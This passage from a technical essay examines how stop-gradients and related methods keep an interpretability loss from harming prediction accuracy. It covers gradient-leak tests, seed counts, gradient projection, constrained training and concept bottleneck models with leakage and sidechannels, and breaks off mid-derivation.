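A gradient of None is stronger evidence than a gradient of zero, which can occur by coincidence, for instance because a unit is inactive on that batch. None means that the software found no path. The option `materialize_grads` replaces None with zeros, so it should stay off. The difference also matters during training. According to PyTorch's documentation, its optimisers take a step when a gradient is zero but skip the weight when the gradient is None. A step with a zero gradient can still move a weight through momentum or a penalty on its size.

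Two more checks use the same function. The gradient of L_int with respect to ψ should exist; if it doesn't, the detach has also blocked gradients to the interpretation part. The gradient of L_pred with respect to ψ should be None, because the proof assumes that predictions don't depend on ψ.

The gradient test detects a second gradient path or tied weights, but it misses effects from gradient clipping, running averages, random numbers or loss scaling. A more complete test trains the model twice from the same seed for a few hundred steps, with and without the interpretability term, and compares the results number by number. This comparison should include batch normalisation's running averages, which are not trained weights.

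The run without the term should leave out the interpretation part entirely. Setting λ to zero would still create that part and draw its random numbers, so both runs would be disturbed in the same way and comparing them wouldn't reveal the effect. In the other run, a very large λ makes leaks easier to see. If the gradient is fully blocked, θ shouldn't depend on λ, but with shared clipping, a λ of 1,000 would almost stop the encoder from learning. A mixed-precision model needs a longer test because a few hundred steps may not include an overflow.

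Testing for exact equality requires deterministic training. PyTorch does not guarantee identical results across releases or platforms, and some of its GPU operations can give slightly different results on the same machine. The test should therefore use deterministic algorithms, turn off the automatic search for the fastest convolution method, and seed Python, NumPy and the data loader as well as PyTorch. It helps to run the baseline twice first. If those two runs differ, the setup isn't yet deterministic, and a difference between the runs with and without L_int couldn't be attributed to L_int.

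When only the second comparison fails, the first step at which the weights differ helps identify the cause. Rounding usually produces tiny differences that grow slowly, while clipping produces a large difference at the first step where the limit applies. If the weights differ before any training, the cause is the random numbers used for initialisation.

### A comparison that isolates the block

These tests show whether a stop-gradient works, but not whether it was needed. AMCF's experiments left that question open. Answering it requires comparing four arms with the same architecture, data and tuning budget: a model trained only for prediction, one trained with the interpretability loss but no stop-gradient, one trained with the loss and a stop-gradient, and the frozen prediction-only model with an interpretation part fitted afterwards. Each arm needs an accuracy score, and the three with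 explanations also need a separate explanation score.

| Comparison | What the accuracy difference measures | What the explanation difference measures |
|---|---|---|
| Open loss and prediction only | Effect of an unblocked L_int | Not applicable |
| Open loss and blocked loss | Effect of the block | Effect of letting the embedding adapt to the concepts |
| Blocked loss and prediction only | Leaks, which should be zero | Not applicable |
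| Blocked loss and fitted afterwards | Leaks, which should be zero | Effect of fitting to embeddings that are still changing |

The open arm should include several values of λ, because a single value could support either conclusion. The prediction-only and fitted-afterwards arms share a predictor, so the four arms require only three full training runs per seed at each λ.

The number of seeds depends on the smallest difference worth detecting. Let σ be the standard deviation of accuracy between runs that differ only in the seed, and δ the true difference between two arms. With n runs per arm, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of σ√(2/n). At the usual 5% significance level, a result counts as significant if it is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. For an 80% chance of reaching that threshold, the true difference must be another 0.84 standard errors beyond it,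 or 2.80 in all. Setting δ = 2.80σ√(2/n) and solving for n gives

n = 2 × 2.80² × (σ/δ)² ≈ 15.7 (σ/δ)²

Detecting a difference of one standard deviation therefore takes about 16 runs per arm, or 17 with a t-test, which allows for estimating σ from the same runs. Detecting half a standard deviation takes 63. If accuracy has a standard deviation of 0.3 percentage points across seeds, detecting an effect of 0.3 points takes 16 runs per arm, and detecting 0.1 points takes 142. Di Cecco used three runs for each λ, which can reliably detect only differences of at least 2.3 standard deviations. That was enough for the large increase in error at the strongest penalty, but it would be too few for most of the gains and losses of a few tenths of a point in the other studies.

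Testing several values of λ requires more runs. With four independent comparisons at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 19%. Dividing the significance level by four corrects for this but increases the number of runs needed from 16 to 23 per arm.

Using the same seeds in every arm can lower the n above. If ρ is the correlation between the accuracies of two arms that share a seed, the number of pairs needed is (1 − ρ) times that n. With ρ = 0.5, about eight pairs would be enough. The correlation between the open and blocked arms might be much weaker, because their weights diverge after the first step, so a pilot study should measure it.

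If the block works, comparing the prediction-only and blocked arms gives a ρ of exactly 1 and differences of exactly zero. No number of seeds can prove that two averages are equal. Even with 16 runs per arm, the 95% confidence interval extends about 0.7 standard deviations either side of the measured difference. Two deterministic runs that end with identical weights are better evidence for this comparison. The repeated seeds can then be used to measure how much predictive accuracy would be lost without the block.

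## Partial blocks and other ways to keep the two losses apart

A full block keeps the accuracy of a prediction-only model, but it rules out any gain in accuracy and does not make the embedding more legible. Other designs let through part of the interpretability gradient, or let it through only when it does not oppose the prediction gradient. The designs below are ordered by how many of the prediction weights L_int can reach, from none to all.

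### Designs that let nothing through

The simplest method is the linear probe, which Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio introduced in 2016 to study the layers of a network. A probe is a linear classifier that predicts a label from one layer's activations. Training changes only the probe's own weights. Fitting one probe per genre to the film embeddings would give every film a set of genre scores without changing any predicted rating. If a probe is accurate, the label is easy to read from that layer, but the network may not use that information.

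*InterpNET* (Barratt, 2017) replaces the probe with a network that writes sentences. A classifier identifies a bird's species from 8,192 precomputed image features. The explanation network takes the classifier's activations, from the input features to the class probabilities, and describes the markings that distinguish the bird. Barratt stops the gradient at those activations so that the explanation loss can't lower accuracy. He also trains the classifier to convergence first, then updates only the explanation network, which would have protected the classifier even without the stop-gradient.

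The table shows accuracy and METEOR, a score for how closely a generated sentence matches human-written ones.

| Input to the explanation network | METEOR | Classification accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Image features only | 32.2 | 81.3 |
| Class probabilities only | 35.0 | 81.3 |
| All activations, one hidden layer | 36.1 | 81.5 |
| All activations, two hidden layers | 37.9 | 79.0 |
| All activations, three hidden layers | 31.7 | 76.7 |

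Accuracy falls by almost five points between one hidden layer and three. The explanation loss can't be responsible, because the classifier has finished training before that loss applies. Barratt thinks the deeper classifiers overfit. A full block protects a given classifier from the explanation loss, but a designer who chose the depth with the best explanations would still end up with a classifier 2.5 points less accurate than the best one. The network in the second row received only the class probabilities and scored nearly as well as one that received everything. Many of the explanations may therefore describe a typical member of the species rather than the bird in the picture.

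CounterNet arrived at a full block in two stages. Guo, Nguyen and Yadav (2021), in *CounterNet*, explain a prediction with a counterfactual example, a changed input that gets the opposite answer. For a rejected loan application x, this is a similar application x′ that the model would accept. An encoder and a predictor produce the answer ŷ_x, a number between 0 and 1, and a third network, the generator, uses their outputs to produce x′. With y for the true answer, the losses for one example are

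L_pred = (y − ŷ_x)²

L_int = λ₂(ŷ_x − (1 − ŷ_x′))² + λ₃‖x − x′‖²

The first term of L_int measures validity and is low when the predictions for x and x′ are opposite. The second is low when x′ is close to x. Because validity depends on the prediction for x′, training has to pass x′ back through the encoder and the predictor. The predictor can then lower L_int in a harmful way, by giving opposite predictions for two almost identical inputs.

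Guo and colleagues prove that the gradients of the prediction and validity losses point in opposing directions as x′ approaches x. Their proof uses the true answer y in the validity term, but the training loss uses the model's own answer ŷ_x there. When x′ equals x, the validity term in the training loss is (2ŷ_x − 1)², which pulls the answer towards 0.5. This opposes the prediction loss only on examples that the model already classifies correctly. If y = 1, for example, the two losses conflict when ŷ_x = 0.8, but both push the answer up when ŷ_x = 0.3.

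An early version of the method updates all the weights twice per batch, first for L_pred and then for L_int. Under plain gradient descent with small steps, this has almost the same effect as one update on the sum, so L_int is still an open loss. Accuracy was nevertheless close to that of the same encoder and predictor trained on L_pred alone. Across six data sets, it ranged from 1.4 points lower to 1.2 points higher, and averaged 0.1 points lower. The largest differences came from the smallest data sets. The 1.4 points, for example, amount to at most eight of 569 tumour records.

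As an ablation, Guo and colleagues merged the two updates into one. They describe a much worse learning curve for the validity term, but no comparable harm to L_pred. Splitting the updates may have helped because of the optimiser. They used Adam, which largely cancels a constant scaling of the loss, so the small weights on the explanation terms (0.2 and 0.01) may matter less when those terms are updated separately.

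The documentation of relax, a software library that includes CounterNet, describes a stricter procedure in which the second update changes only the generator. The gradient of L_int still passes through the predictor and the encoder, but only L_pred updates their weights. According to the documentation, this improves convergence and makes the predictor more robust to adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to change the model's answer. The robustness claim fits the conflict above, since a predictor that learns to give opposite answers to neighbouring inputs is vulnerable to such alterations.

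The version Guo and colleagues published in 2023 identifies the same two problems. It reports that about 100% of the counterfactual examples were valid, compared with at least 98.7% on every data set in the early version. Other details may have changed between versions, but there is no sign that the explanations needed a predictor that adapted to them.

### Blocking only the lowest layer

In *Incorporating Priors with Feature Attribution on Text Classification*, Liu and Avci (2019) let L_int change the upper layers of a network but not the word embeddings below them. Their classifier flags toxic comments on Wikipedia. With ordinary training, it gave the sentence "I am gay" a 91.5% probability of being toxic, because words for certain groups often occur in abusive comments.

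Their interpretability loss acts on an attribution, a number that measures how much each word contributed to the prediction. They use integrated gradients. Write e for the embeddings of the words in a comment, e′ for an uninformative baseline input, and f for the predicted probability of toxicity. The attribution of word i is

a_i = (e_i − e′_i) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂e_i (e′ + α(e − e′)) dα

As α goes from 0 to 1, the input moves in a straight line from the baseline to the comment, and the integral averages the slope of f along that line. The words' attributions add up to the difference between the predictions for the comment and the baseline. L_int is the sum of a_i² over words from a list of identity terms, so it is zero when none of those words contributes to the prediction.

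Liu and Avci treat the embeddings along the integrated-gradients path as constants when they compute the gradient of L_int, so the embeddings learn only from the prediction loss, while the convolutional layers learn from both losses. They say that a gradient through the path would break the properties that justify integrated gradients, and that the second derivatives for the embedding table are slow to compute. Their purpose was not to protect accuracy.

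L_int still affects the embeddings indirectly, because it changes the layers above them, which changes the prediction gradient they receive. In the ordinary classifier, the nearest neighbours of "gay" were all insults and swear words. With the attribution loss, the nearest neighbour of "gay" was the padding symbol that fills out short comments, and "homosexual" also moved to a more neutral neighbourhood.

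The table gives averages over five runs. F1 combines the share of flagged comments that are toxic with the share of toxic comments that the classifier flags. The artificial sentences are the same templates filled with different identity terms.

| Test data | Measure | Prediction loss only | With attribution loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| All comments | Accuracy | 0.955 | 0.958 |
| All comments | F1 | 0.728 | 0.752 |
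| All comments | AUROC | 0.948 | 0.960 |
| Comments with identity terms | Accuracy | 0.931 | 0.934 |
| Comments with identity terms | F1 | 0.692 | 0.697 |
| Comments with identity terms | AUROC | 0.910 | 0.949 |
| Artificial sentences | AUROC | 0.885 | 0.952 |

The interpretability loss did not lower accuracy, but the small gains are less certain. Liu and Avci tried values of λ in powers of ten and kept the one with the best F1 on development data, so their method had several chances at a good score and the baseline had only one. For each test set, they report only the largest variance across all the entries, which is too coarse to show whether a gain of 0.003 is real. The rise in AUROC on comments with identity terms is large enough that it is probably real.

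On that subset, the share of comments wrongly flagged as toxic fell from 1.1% to 0.8%, while the share of toxic comments missed stayed at nearly 6% of the total. On the artificial sentences, differences in the false-alarm rate between identity terms almost disappeared. Replacing every identity term with the same symbol instead of using the attribution loss also removed those differences, but it lowered accuracy on all comments to 0.939. Training with the attribution loss took 30 minutes instead of one, or six minutes with a rougher approximation of the integral.

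The same method can also raise an attribution. When Liu and Avci set a target of 1 for known toxic words, accuracy improved by a wide margin with 1% or 5% of the training data, and the gain shrank with more data. Dziugaite and colleagues' analysis of constraints predicts this pattern. But at 1% and 5%, a rule that flags any comment containing a listed word outperformed the networks trained with and without the target.

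None of these experiments includes a version that lets L_int reach the embeddings, so they don't measure what this partial block contributes to accuracy.

### Blocks that depend on the example

A stop-gradient can also apply to some training examples and not others. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, use this to decide which part of an embedding learns from which data. They multiply the gradient by a mask m that depends on the example's label, and implement it by replacing a layer's output z with

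m ⊙ z + (1 − m) ⊙ sg(z)

The two terms add up to z, so the forward computation is unchanged. In the backward pass, entries where m is 1 receive the whole gradient and entries where m is 0 receive none.

They tested it on an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short vector and then reconstructs the image from it. The images were handwritten digits and the vector had 32 entries. For images of 0 to 4, only the top 16 entries received the gradient, and for images of 5 to 9, only the bottom 16. No L_int compares the vector with a concept. The labels affect training only through the mask, which restricts the gradient of the task's own loss instead of an interpretability loss. Some concept models also use this reversal.

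Routing alone may not separate the digits, because features learned from some digits also work for others. An ordinary autoencoder trained on only half of the digits could reconstruct the other half well. Cloud and colleagues therefore added a penalty on the absolute values of the vector's entries, which encourages the network to leave entries at zero when they aren't needed to reconstruct an image.

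To test the separation, they trained a second decoder on the bottom half of the vector, without letting it affect the encoder. It reconstructed 5 to 9 but produced almost the same blurred image for every digit from 0 to 4, so the bottom half held little information about those digits. The result barely varied over 20 runs. This is stronger evidence of separation than a low training loss, since the second decoder could use any information in the bottom half. The main decoder, which used the whole vector, reconstructed all ten digits with low error. They compared its error with that of the test decoders but not with an ordinary autoencoder's, which would have shown how much the separation increased reconstruction error.

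### A stop-gradient inside an open loss

The image-reasoning system of Xiao and colleagues detaches only the weights inside its added loss, which otherwise stays open to the language model. The loss trains a series of internal vectors to preserve the part of the image that the answer depends on. For one example it is

L_int = Σ_t sg(w_t) h_t

Here h_t measures how far vector t falls short of the required similarity to the relevant part of the image, compared with parts of other images. The weight w_t is larger for vectors that receive more attention from the correct answer than from wrong ones. Without the stop-gradient, the product rule would give two terms:

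∇(w_t h_t) = w_t ∇h_t + h_t ∇w_t

Training can lower the weighted loss w_t h_t by improving the vector or by reducing the weight w_t. It reduces the weight most strongly where the vector is worst. If w_t = 0.5 and h_t = 0.4, for instance, halving the weight cuts the loss from 0.2 to 0.1 without improving the vector.

Average accuracy was 62.4% with equal weights on all the vectors, 62.6% with unequal weights but no stop-gradient, and 63.7% with the full method, which uses both unequal weights and the stop-gradient. Almost all the benefit of unequal weights therefore depended on the stop-gradient. Accuracy was 60.4% without the added loss, so the full method's open loss raised it by 3.3 points. Over three seeds, the full method and the version without the loss each had a standard deviation of 0.2 points.

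The vectors became more closely tied to the image but did not become readable. In the middle layers, the answer's attention to the relevant region was about twice its attention to background regions of the same size, up from 1.3 times or less. But when Xiao and colleagues translated 376 of the vectors into the model's vocabulary, every one came out as the same punctuation mark.

### Scaling the gradient and raising λ gradually

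Cloud and colleagues' formula also works with mask values between 0 and 1. If the interpretation part receives mz + (1 − m)sg(z), where m is a single number for the whole embedding, its own parameters still receive their full gradient, while the encoder receives the interpretability gradient multiplied by m.

Scaling sounds like a compromise between an open loss and a block, but it doesn't create new compromises between accuracy and interpretability. Training settles where both of these conditions hold:

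∇_θ L_pred + mλ∇_θ L_int = 0

∇_ψ L_int = 0

These are the conditions for an open loss with weight mλ. With λ = 0.5 and m = 0.1, the shared weights settle where they would with an open loss at λ = 0.05. In the one-number example used to discuss competing gradients, an open loss at λ = 0.05 gives a prediction loss of 0.009, compared with 0.444 at λ = 0.5. Scaling can still change which of several solutions a deep network reaches, because the interpretation part learns faster relative to the encoder.

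A schedule for λ is another way to influence that. A common form is

λ_t = λ · min(1, t/T)

which raises the weight in a straight line over the first T steps. This keeps L_int weak while the genre vectors are still random, but under plain gradient descent it also slows their own learning. Raising m instead avoids this. The genre vectors start behind a full block, fit themselves to the embeddings, and only then begin to pull on them. Neither schedule removes the final cost, since the last part of training uses the full weight.

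Liu and Avci tested an abrupt version of such a schedule by training a finished toxicity classifier for two more epochs with the attribution loss added. Accuracy on all comments stayed at 0.955, and F1 fell from 0.728 to 0.720. AUROC on the artificial sentences rose from 0.885 to 0.925, but using both losses throughout gave 0.952. In this case, introducing L_int late gave less of the benefit and no better accuracy.

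### Dropping or projecting an opposing gradient

Scaling weakens the interpretability gradient everywhere, including where it would help the prediction. Another family of methods compares the two gradients at every step. Write g_p for the prediction gradient and g_i for the interpretability gradient, already multiplied by λ. If their dot product is zero or positive, a small step against g_i doesn't raise L_pred. If it is negative, the gradients conflict. Unsupervised Thoughts compares three rules:

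- Drop g_i whenever the gradients conflict, and otherwise keep it whole.
- Multiply g_i by the cosine of the angle between the gradients, or by zero if the cosine is negative.
- Keep g_i when the gradients agree, and when they conflict, remove only the part of it that opposes g_p.

Yunshu Du, Wojciech Czarnecki and their colleagues proposed the dropping and cosine rules. The last rule is a projection. In a conflict, it replaces g_i with

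g_i − (g_p · g_i / ‖g_p‖²) g_p

The comedy film from the first worked example had g_p = (−2, −1) and g_i = (0, 1). Their dot product is −1, so they conflict, and ‖g_p‖² is 5. The projected gradient is (0, 1) + 0.2 × (−2, −1) = (−0.4, 0.8). Its dot product with g_p is 0.8 − 0.8 = 0, so it no longer conflicts with the prediction gradient. Adding it to g_p gives (−2.4, −0.2), and a step of size 0.1 moves the film from (0.5, 1.0) to (0.74, 1.02). The table compares this with other treatments of the same gradient. In every row the comedy vector moves to (0.5, 0.1), as before.

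| Treatment of the interpretability gradient | Film embedding after the step | L_pred | L_int |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open loss | (0.70, 1.00) | 0.64 | 0.85 |
| Scaled by 0.5 | (0.70, 1.05) | 0.60 | 0.94 |
| Projected | (0.74, 1.02) | 0.56 | 0.90 |
| Dropped, or blocked by a stop-gradient | (0.70, 1.10) | 0.56 | 1.04 |

Projection gives the same prediction loss as a full block but a lower interpretability loss, because it moves the film in a direction that doesn't affect this user's rating. A full block never uses such directions. When L_pred is flat in some directions, projection can therefore find some of the changes that lower the interpretability loss without raising L_pred.

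This protection is weaker than the block's guarantee because it holds only for one small step and only for the batch that supplied g_p. In the example, the film moved in a direction that might matter to another user. If g_p is zero, the projection removes nothing, so the full interpretability gradient passes through until L_pred begins to rise.

Unsupervised Thoughts illustrates the difference between dropping and projecting with a point moving in the plane. The main loss is the squared distance to a circle of radius 1 around the origin, and the auxiliary loss is the squared distance to (2, 0). The best solution is (1, 0), the place on the circle nearest to (2, 0). With plain gradient descent from (0, 2), the dropping and cosine rules both left the point on the circle far from (1, 0). Once the point moved just inside the circle, the two gradients conflicted, so both rules discarded the auxiliary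 gradient. The main loss then moved the point back towards the circle from the inside, where the gradients still conflicted. Projection kept the part of the auxiliary gradient that runs along the circle and reached (1, 0). With Adam, whose momentum can carry the point back across the circle, all three rules reached (1, 0), and projection was the fastest.

The post also tested the rules on neural networks. One network predicted whether annotators had called a face attractive and, as an auxiliary task, the positions of the eyes, nose and mouth. Projection did moderately better than a weighted sum. On artificial data, where the two tasks used different inputs, projection did better only when it used a running average of the prediction gradient over many batches instead of the current batch's gradient. A single batch gives a noisy estimate of g_p, so projecting against it can remove the wrong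 part of g_i. The post did not score the auxiliary tasks separately.

### Setting a limit on the prediction loss

A designer often knows how much accuracy a product can afford to lose but has no idea what value of λ corresponds to it. Constrained training starts from that limit:

minimise L_int subject to L_pred ≤ c

where c might be the prediction-only model's loss plus 1%. The usual method introduces a multiplier μ and trains the weights on L_int + μ(L_pred − c). After each step, it adjusts the multiplier:

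μ ← max(0, μ + η(L_pred − c))

μ grows while L_pred is above the limit, which gives prediction more weight in training, and shrinks while L_pred is below it, which gives L_int more influence. Dividing the training loss by μ gives L_pred + L_int/μ plus a constant, so the method amounts to an open loss whose weight λ = 1/μ adjusts automatically during training.

In the one-number example, L_pred = (z − 3)² and L_int = (z − 1)². If L_pred is limited to c = 0.25, the embedding settles at z = 2.5, where L_int is 2.25. The multiplier on the limit is then 3, which is equivalent to λ = 1/3. A sweep over λ would take several runs to find this solution, but one constrained run can find it if the designer has already trained a prediction-only model to choose c and the multiplier doesn't oscillate. The limit applies only to training loss, so the designer still has to check on validation data whether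 accuracy is acceptable.

Gradients from L_int reach every shared weight here, but the limit bounds how much they can hurt prediction. When the frontier isn't convex, the constrained problem also allows trade-offs between the two losses that a weighted sum can't reach, although the simple multiplier method above may not converge to them.

### IGBO and the comparison with a tuned weighted sum

Fouladi and Rahmani (2026), in *Interpretability-Guided Bi-objective Optimization*, apply projection to an interpretability loss. Their method, IGBO, starts from a graph that specifies which input features should matter more than others. L_int is zero when the differences in average attribution all fall within set intervals. With g₁ for the gradient of L_pred and g₂ for that of L_int, both without weights, the update direction is

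λg₁ + (1 − λ)g₂ if the gradients agree

λg₂⊥ + (1 − λ)g₁⊥ if they conflict

where g₂⊥ is g₂ without its component along g₁, and g₁⊥ is g₁ without its component along g₂. Both losses are projected, so a small step against this direction lowers both of them.

With this formula, a large λ favours prediction when the gradients agree but interpretability when they conflict, because then only the term with weight 1 − λ lowers L_pred. At λ = 0.9, prediction's weight drops from nine tenths to one tenth when the gradients conflict. The paper doesn't discuss this side effect, which disappears at λ = 0.5, the value in its main experiment.

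Requiring every step to lower both losses can also stop training too soon. In the one-number example, the gradients are exactly opposed everywhere between z = 1 and z = 3, and IGBO's projection step does not apply there. Training would stop at about z = 1 if it started from z = 0, and at about z = 3 if it started from z = 5. L_pred is 4 at the first point and 0 at the second. The compromise therefore depends on the starting point and not on λ, whereas a weighted sum reaches the same point from either side. Gradients in a large network are rarely in such complete conflict, but Fouladi and Rahmani's proof guarantees only convergence to a point where no small step improves both losses, and there are usually many such points.

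Fouladi and Rahmani's experiment appears to show a large gain in accuracy. They trained a small neural network, the teacher, on an artificial regression task with ten features and took the feature graph from it. They then trained two linear models, one on prediction alone and one with IGBO. Mean squared error on validation data was 1,004 without IGBO and 292 with it, a 71% reduction. The interpretability loss was 0.0004 without IGBO and 0.0005 with it, so IGBO satisfied the constraints on the features no better. They conclude that the ordinary model settled in a poor minimum and that the graph led IGBO to a better one.

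Every minimum of a linear model with squared error has the same, lowest possible training error, and with 1,000 examples for 11 weights there is little overfitting for L_int to correct. The ordinary model had probably not finished training. If it used the teacher's settings, it took about 3,840 steps with Adam at a step size of 0.001, which lets each weight move by roughly 4 at most. Given how the data were generated, the best slope for each feature is about 10. IGBO may have moved the weights toward those values faster, but a longer run or a larger step size would probably have closed the gap. The experiment also doesn't compare IGBO with a weighted sum of the same two losses with a tuned λ, which is the comparison that matters most here.

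Specialised update rules should make little difference. If the frontier between the two losses is convex, a sweep over λ can find every optimal compromise, so another update rule can't produce a better one. It can only reach one with less tuning, or steer a deep network to a different solution. *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning* (Kurin et al., 2022) tested this on ordinary multi-task problems and found that adding up the losses, with standard regularisation, matched or beat the specialised optimisers. Its tasks did not include interpretability losses. A fair test for those would give the weighted sum as many tuning runs as the specialised optimiser and compare explanation scores at equal accuracy.

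## Concept models that block the prediction loss instead

In a recommender such as AMCF, a stop-gradient protects the predictions from the interpretability loss. Concept bottleneck models compute the prediction from the concepts, so the gradient of the prediction loss passes back through the concepts to the rest of the network. If a variable named "comedy" would predict ratings better by measuring something slightly different, this gradient will push it that way. To preserve the concepts' meaning, a designer can use a stop-gradient to block the prediction loss instead.

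### Three ways to train a bottleneck

In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) turn an ordinary network into a bottleneck model by resizing one layer to have one unit per concept, then training each unit to match a human label. The first part of the network, g, predicts the concepts ĉ = g(x) from the input x, and the second part, f, uses them to make the final prediction. In one of their examples, g estimates ten features from a knee x-ray, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space, and f grades the severity of arthritis from those features.

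A radiologist who sees that the model has mistaken an artefact for a bone spur can correct the bone-spur value, and f then computes a new grade. Koh and colleagues call this an intervention. It has no effect in a network that predicts the concepts alongside the target, because its target prediction doesn't depend on them.

Here L_int is the error of the predicted concepts against their true labels c. The three training schemes differ in what f receives as input and in which losses can change g.

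| Scheme | Input to f during training | Loss that trains g |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | True concepts c | L_int |
| Sequential | Predicted concepts ĉ, from a finished g | L_int |
| Joint | Predicted concepts ĉ | L_pred + λL_int |

Sequential training freezes g before training f. Training both at once on f(sg[g(x)]) would give the same g, so sequential training in effect blocks the prediction loss from g completely, reversing the roles of the two losses. Independent training has nothing to block, since f doesn't receive g's output until the model is in use. Its drawback is that f is trained on perfect concepts but then receives imperfect ones. In joint training, the prediction loss also updates g. Koh and colleagues note that the joint scheme approaches the sequential one as λ grows and an ordinary network as λ falls to zero.

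They compared the schemes on 36,369 knee x-rays and on 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species with 112 yes-or-no attributes. The networks date from 2020, so the differences between rows matter more than the error rates. The network in the last row has no bottleneck and predicts the concepts as a second task.

| Model | Arthritis grade (RMSE) | Arthritis concepts (RMSE) | Bird species (% wrong) | Bird concepts (% wrong) |
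|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 0.529 | 24.0 | 3.4 |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 0.527 | 24.3 | 3.4 |
| Joint | 0.418 | 0.543 | 19.9 | 3.1 |
| Standard network | 0.441 | – | 17.5 | – |
| Concepts as a second task | 0.425 | – | 16.2 | – |

On the x-rays, blocking the prediction loss did not reduce accuracy. The sequential and joint models had the same error, which was lower than the standard network's. Radiologists use these same ten features to assign the grade, so the concepts contain most of the information needed to predict it. The bottleneck models also matched the standard network's accuracy with far fewer training examples, as one would expect if the concepts act as a useful constraint when data are scarce.

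On the birds, blocking the prediction loss raised error by 4.4 percentage points, the difference between the sequential and joint models. Two standard deviations across seeds were only 0.6 points for either model. The bottleneck also raised error. The joint model's error was 3.7 points higher than that of the network in the last row, which was trained on the concept labels through an open auxiliary loss. That network is a better baseline for the bottleneck than the standard network, which was not trained on the concept labels. Koh and colleagues report no overall trade-off between task accuracy and concept accuracy, but they acknowledge in the caption to their plot of the frontier that the bird results do show one.

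Joint training slightly lowered the concept error on birds, probably because Koh and colleagues had removed noise from the labels by giving all birds of a species the same attributes, chosen by majority vote. The species therefore determines all 112 labels, so a network that gets better at recognising species also gets better at predicting the concepts. On the x-rays, where labels vary between patients with the same grade, joint training raised the concept error slightly, by about as much as the spread between seeds.

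### Leakage

A low concept error doesn't show that a concept variable contains only what its name suggests. In the earlier example of a catalogue of old and new comedies and dramas, the user likes everything except the old dramas. With genre as the only concept, the best possible accuracy was 75%.

Suppose g produces a score for "comedy" that is positive for comedies and negative for dramas. Under joint training, it can learn to give comedies a score of 4, new dramas −4 and old dramas −7. Every genre prediction is then correct, and L_int is low because the scores correspond to probabilities of 0.98, 0.02 and 0.001. But f can pick out the old dramas with a cut-off at −5.5, which raises accuracy to 100%. The network has stored the film's period in its genre score. Hidden information of this kind is called leakage.

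Raising λ helps little in this example because the network can lower L_int further by moving the two drama scores to −10 and −13, which keeps the gap between them. Koh and colleagues' classifiers allow this because, under joint and sequential training, f takes the raw scores as input and not just the yes-or-no answers.

Leakage also undermines interventions. If an operator sets a new drama's genre score to −7 to confirm that it is a drama, the prediction changes from "likes it" to "dislikes it", even though the model had already classified the genre correctly.

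*Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) tested for leakage by training models with a single concept each and comparing them with a predictor that receives the true value of that concept. A model that uses only the concept shouldn't do much better than this predictor. The jointly trained models had far lower error than the predictor, while the independent and sequential models had similar error to it. The paper also notes that interventions worked less well on joint and sequential models than on independent ones in Koh and colleagues' tests.

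Blocking the prediction loss removes the incentive to leak, but some leakage can still occur by accident. If old dramas are easier to recognise as dramas, perhaps because many are in black and white, g will give them lower scores even without the prediction loss. Under sequential training, f learns from those scores and can use the difference.

A stricter remedy is to round each concept to yes or no before passing it to f. In the film example, f then receives the same input for every drama, and accuracy drops back to 75%. *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023) describes the same general tradeoff, in which rounding reduces leakage but makes predictions worse. Rounding also blocks the gradient in ordinary backpropagation, because a step function has zero slope everywhere except at the step.

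### Channels that bypass the concepts

Removing leakage brings back the original problem that the concepts don't contain all the information needed for the prediction. A residual channel, or sidechannel, supplies the missing information outside the concept scores. The model computes an unnamed vector z from the input alongside the concepts, and the final predictor uses both. In the film example, z could carry the period so that the genre score represents only genre.

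However, the channel can carry the genre as well as the period, or the answer itself, and the predictor can then ignore the concepts. Neither the prediction error nor the concept error would reveal this, since the network may predict the concepts perfectly without using them.

Debot and Marra measure the problem by running each model in two modes. The default mode uses the channel normally. The bottleneck mode replaces z with a value that doesn't depend on the input, such as its average over the training data, so only the concepts can distinguish inputs. Their Sidechannel Independence Score (SIS) is the share of inputs for which both modes give the same answer.

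The score comes with a confidence interval, but the example in the paper is wrong. Hoeffding's inequality states that if we measure the score on n independent cases, the chance of missing the true value by ε or more is at most 2e^(−2nε²). Setting this to 5% gives

ε = √(ln 40 / 2n)

For n = 1,000, ε is 0.043, so a measured score of 60% has an interval from 55.7% to 64.3%. Debot and Marra give the interval as 58% to 62%, but one that narrow would need about 4,600 cases.

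A more useful channel also lowers the maximum possible score. If turning the channel on raises accuracy from a to b, the answer must change in at least a fraction b − a of cases, so the SIS can't exceed 1 − (b − a). In the film example, a channel that carries only the period raises accuracy from 75% to 100%, which limits the score to 75%. A low SIS can therefore mean that the model ignores good concepts or that the concepts are incomplete.

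A high score can also mislead. Suppose 90% of the faces in a data set are young. A model that predicts "young" for every face in bottleneck mode and is nearly always right in default mode scores about 90%, even though its concepts contributed nothing.

### Penalising reliance on the channel

Debot and Marra turn the comparison between the two modes into a loss. The SIS counts matching answers, which gives gradient descent no slope to follow, so they penalise the difference between the predicted probabilities instead:

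L = L_pred + αL_int + βD

Here D measures the distance between the two modes' probability distributions, and α and β are weights. D is an open loss, so it can lower accuracy. But Debot and Marra do prevent the prediction loss from affecting the concepts, by rounding them and stopping the gradient there.

The experiments used two data sets. CelebA has 200,000 photographs of celebrities, and the task is to predict whether annotators labelled a face male, young and attractive, using other attributes such as blond hair as concepts. Those attributes are not enough to determine the answer. In MNIST-Addition, the task is to predict the sum of two handwritten digits, and the concepts are sufficient because they identify each digit.

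Without the penalty, the most accurate models had low scores, even on MNIST-Addition, where a flexible predictor doesn't need the channel. Flexible models trained with the penalty added digits accurately and hardly used the channel. On CelebA, a stronger penalty raised SIS but lowered accuracy. The penalty also made predictions respond more to corrected concepts.

Models with a linear predictor could not have both on MNIST-Addition. They were either accurate and dependent on the channel or independent of it and inaccurate. A short argument explains why. To recognise a sum of 1, a linear predictor adds a weight for the first digit to a weight for the second and checks whether the total exceeds a threshold t. Write a₀ and a₁ for the weights when the first digit is 0 or 1, and b₀ and b₁ for the second. The pairs (0, 1) and (1, 0) must pass, so

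a₀ + b₁ > t and a₁ + b₀ > t

The pairs (0, 0) and (1, 1) must fail, so

a₀ + b₀ < t and a₁ + b₁ < t

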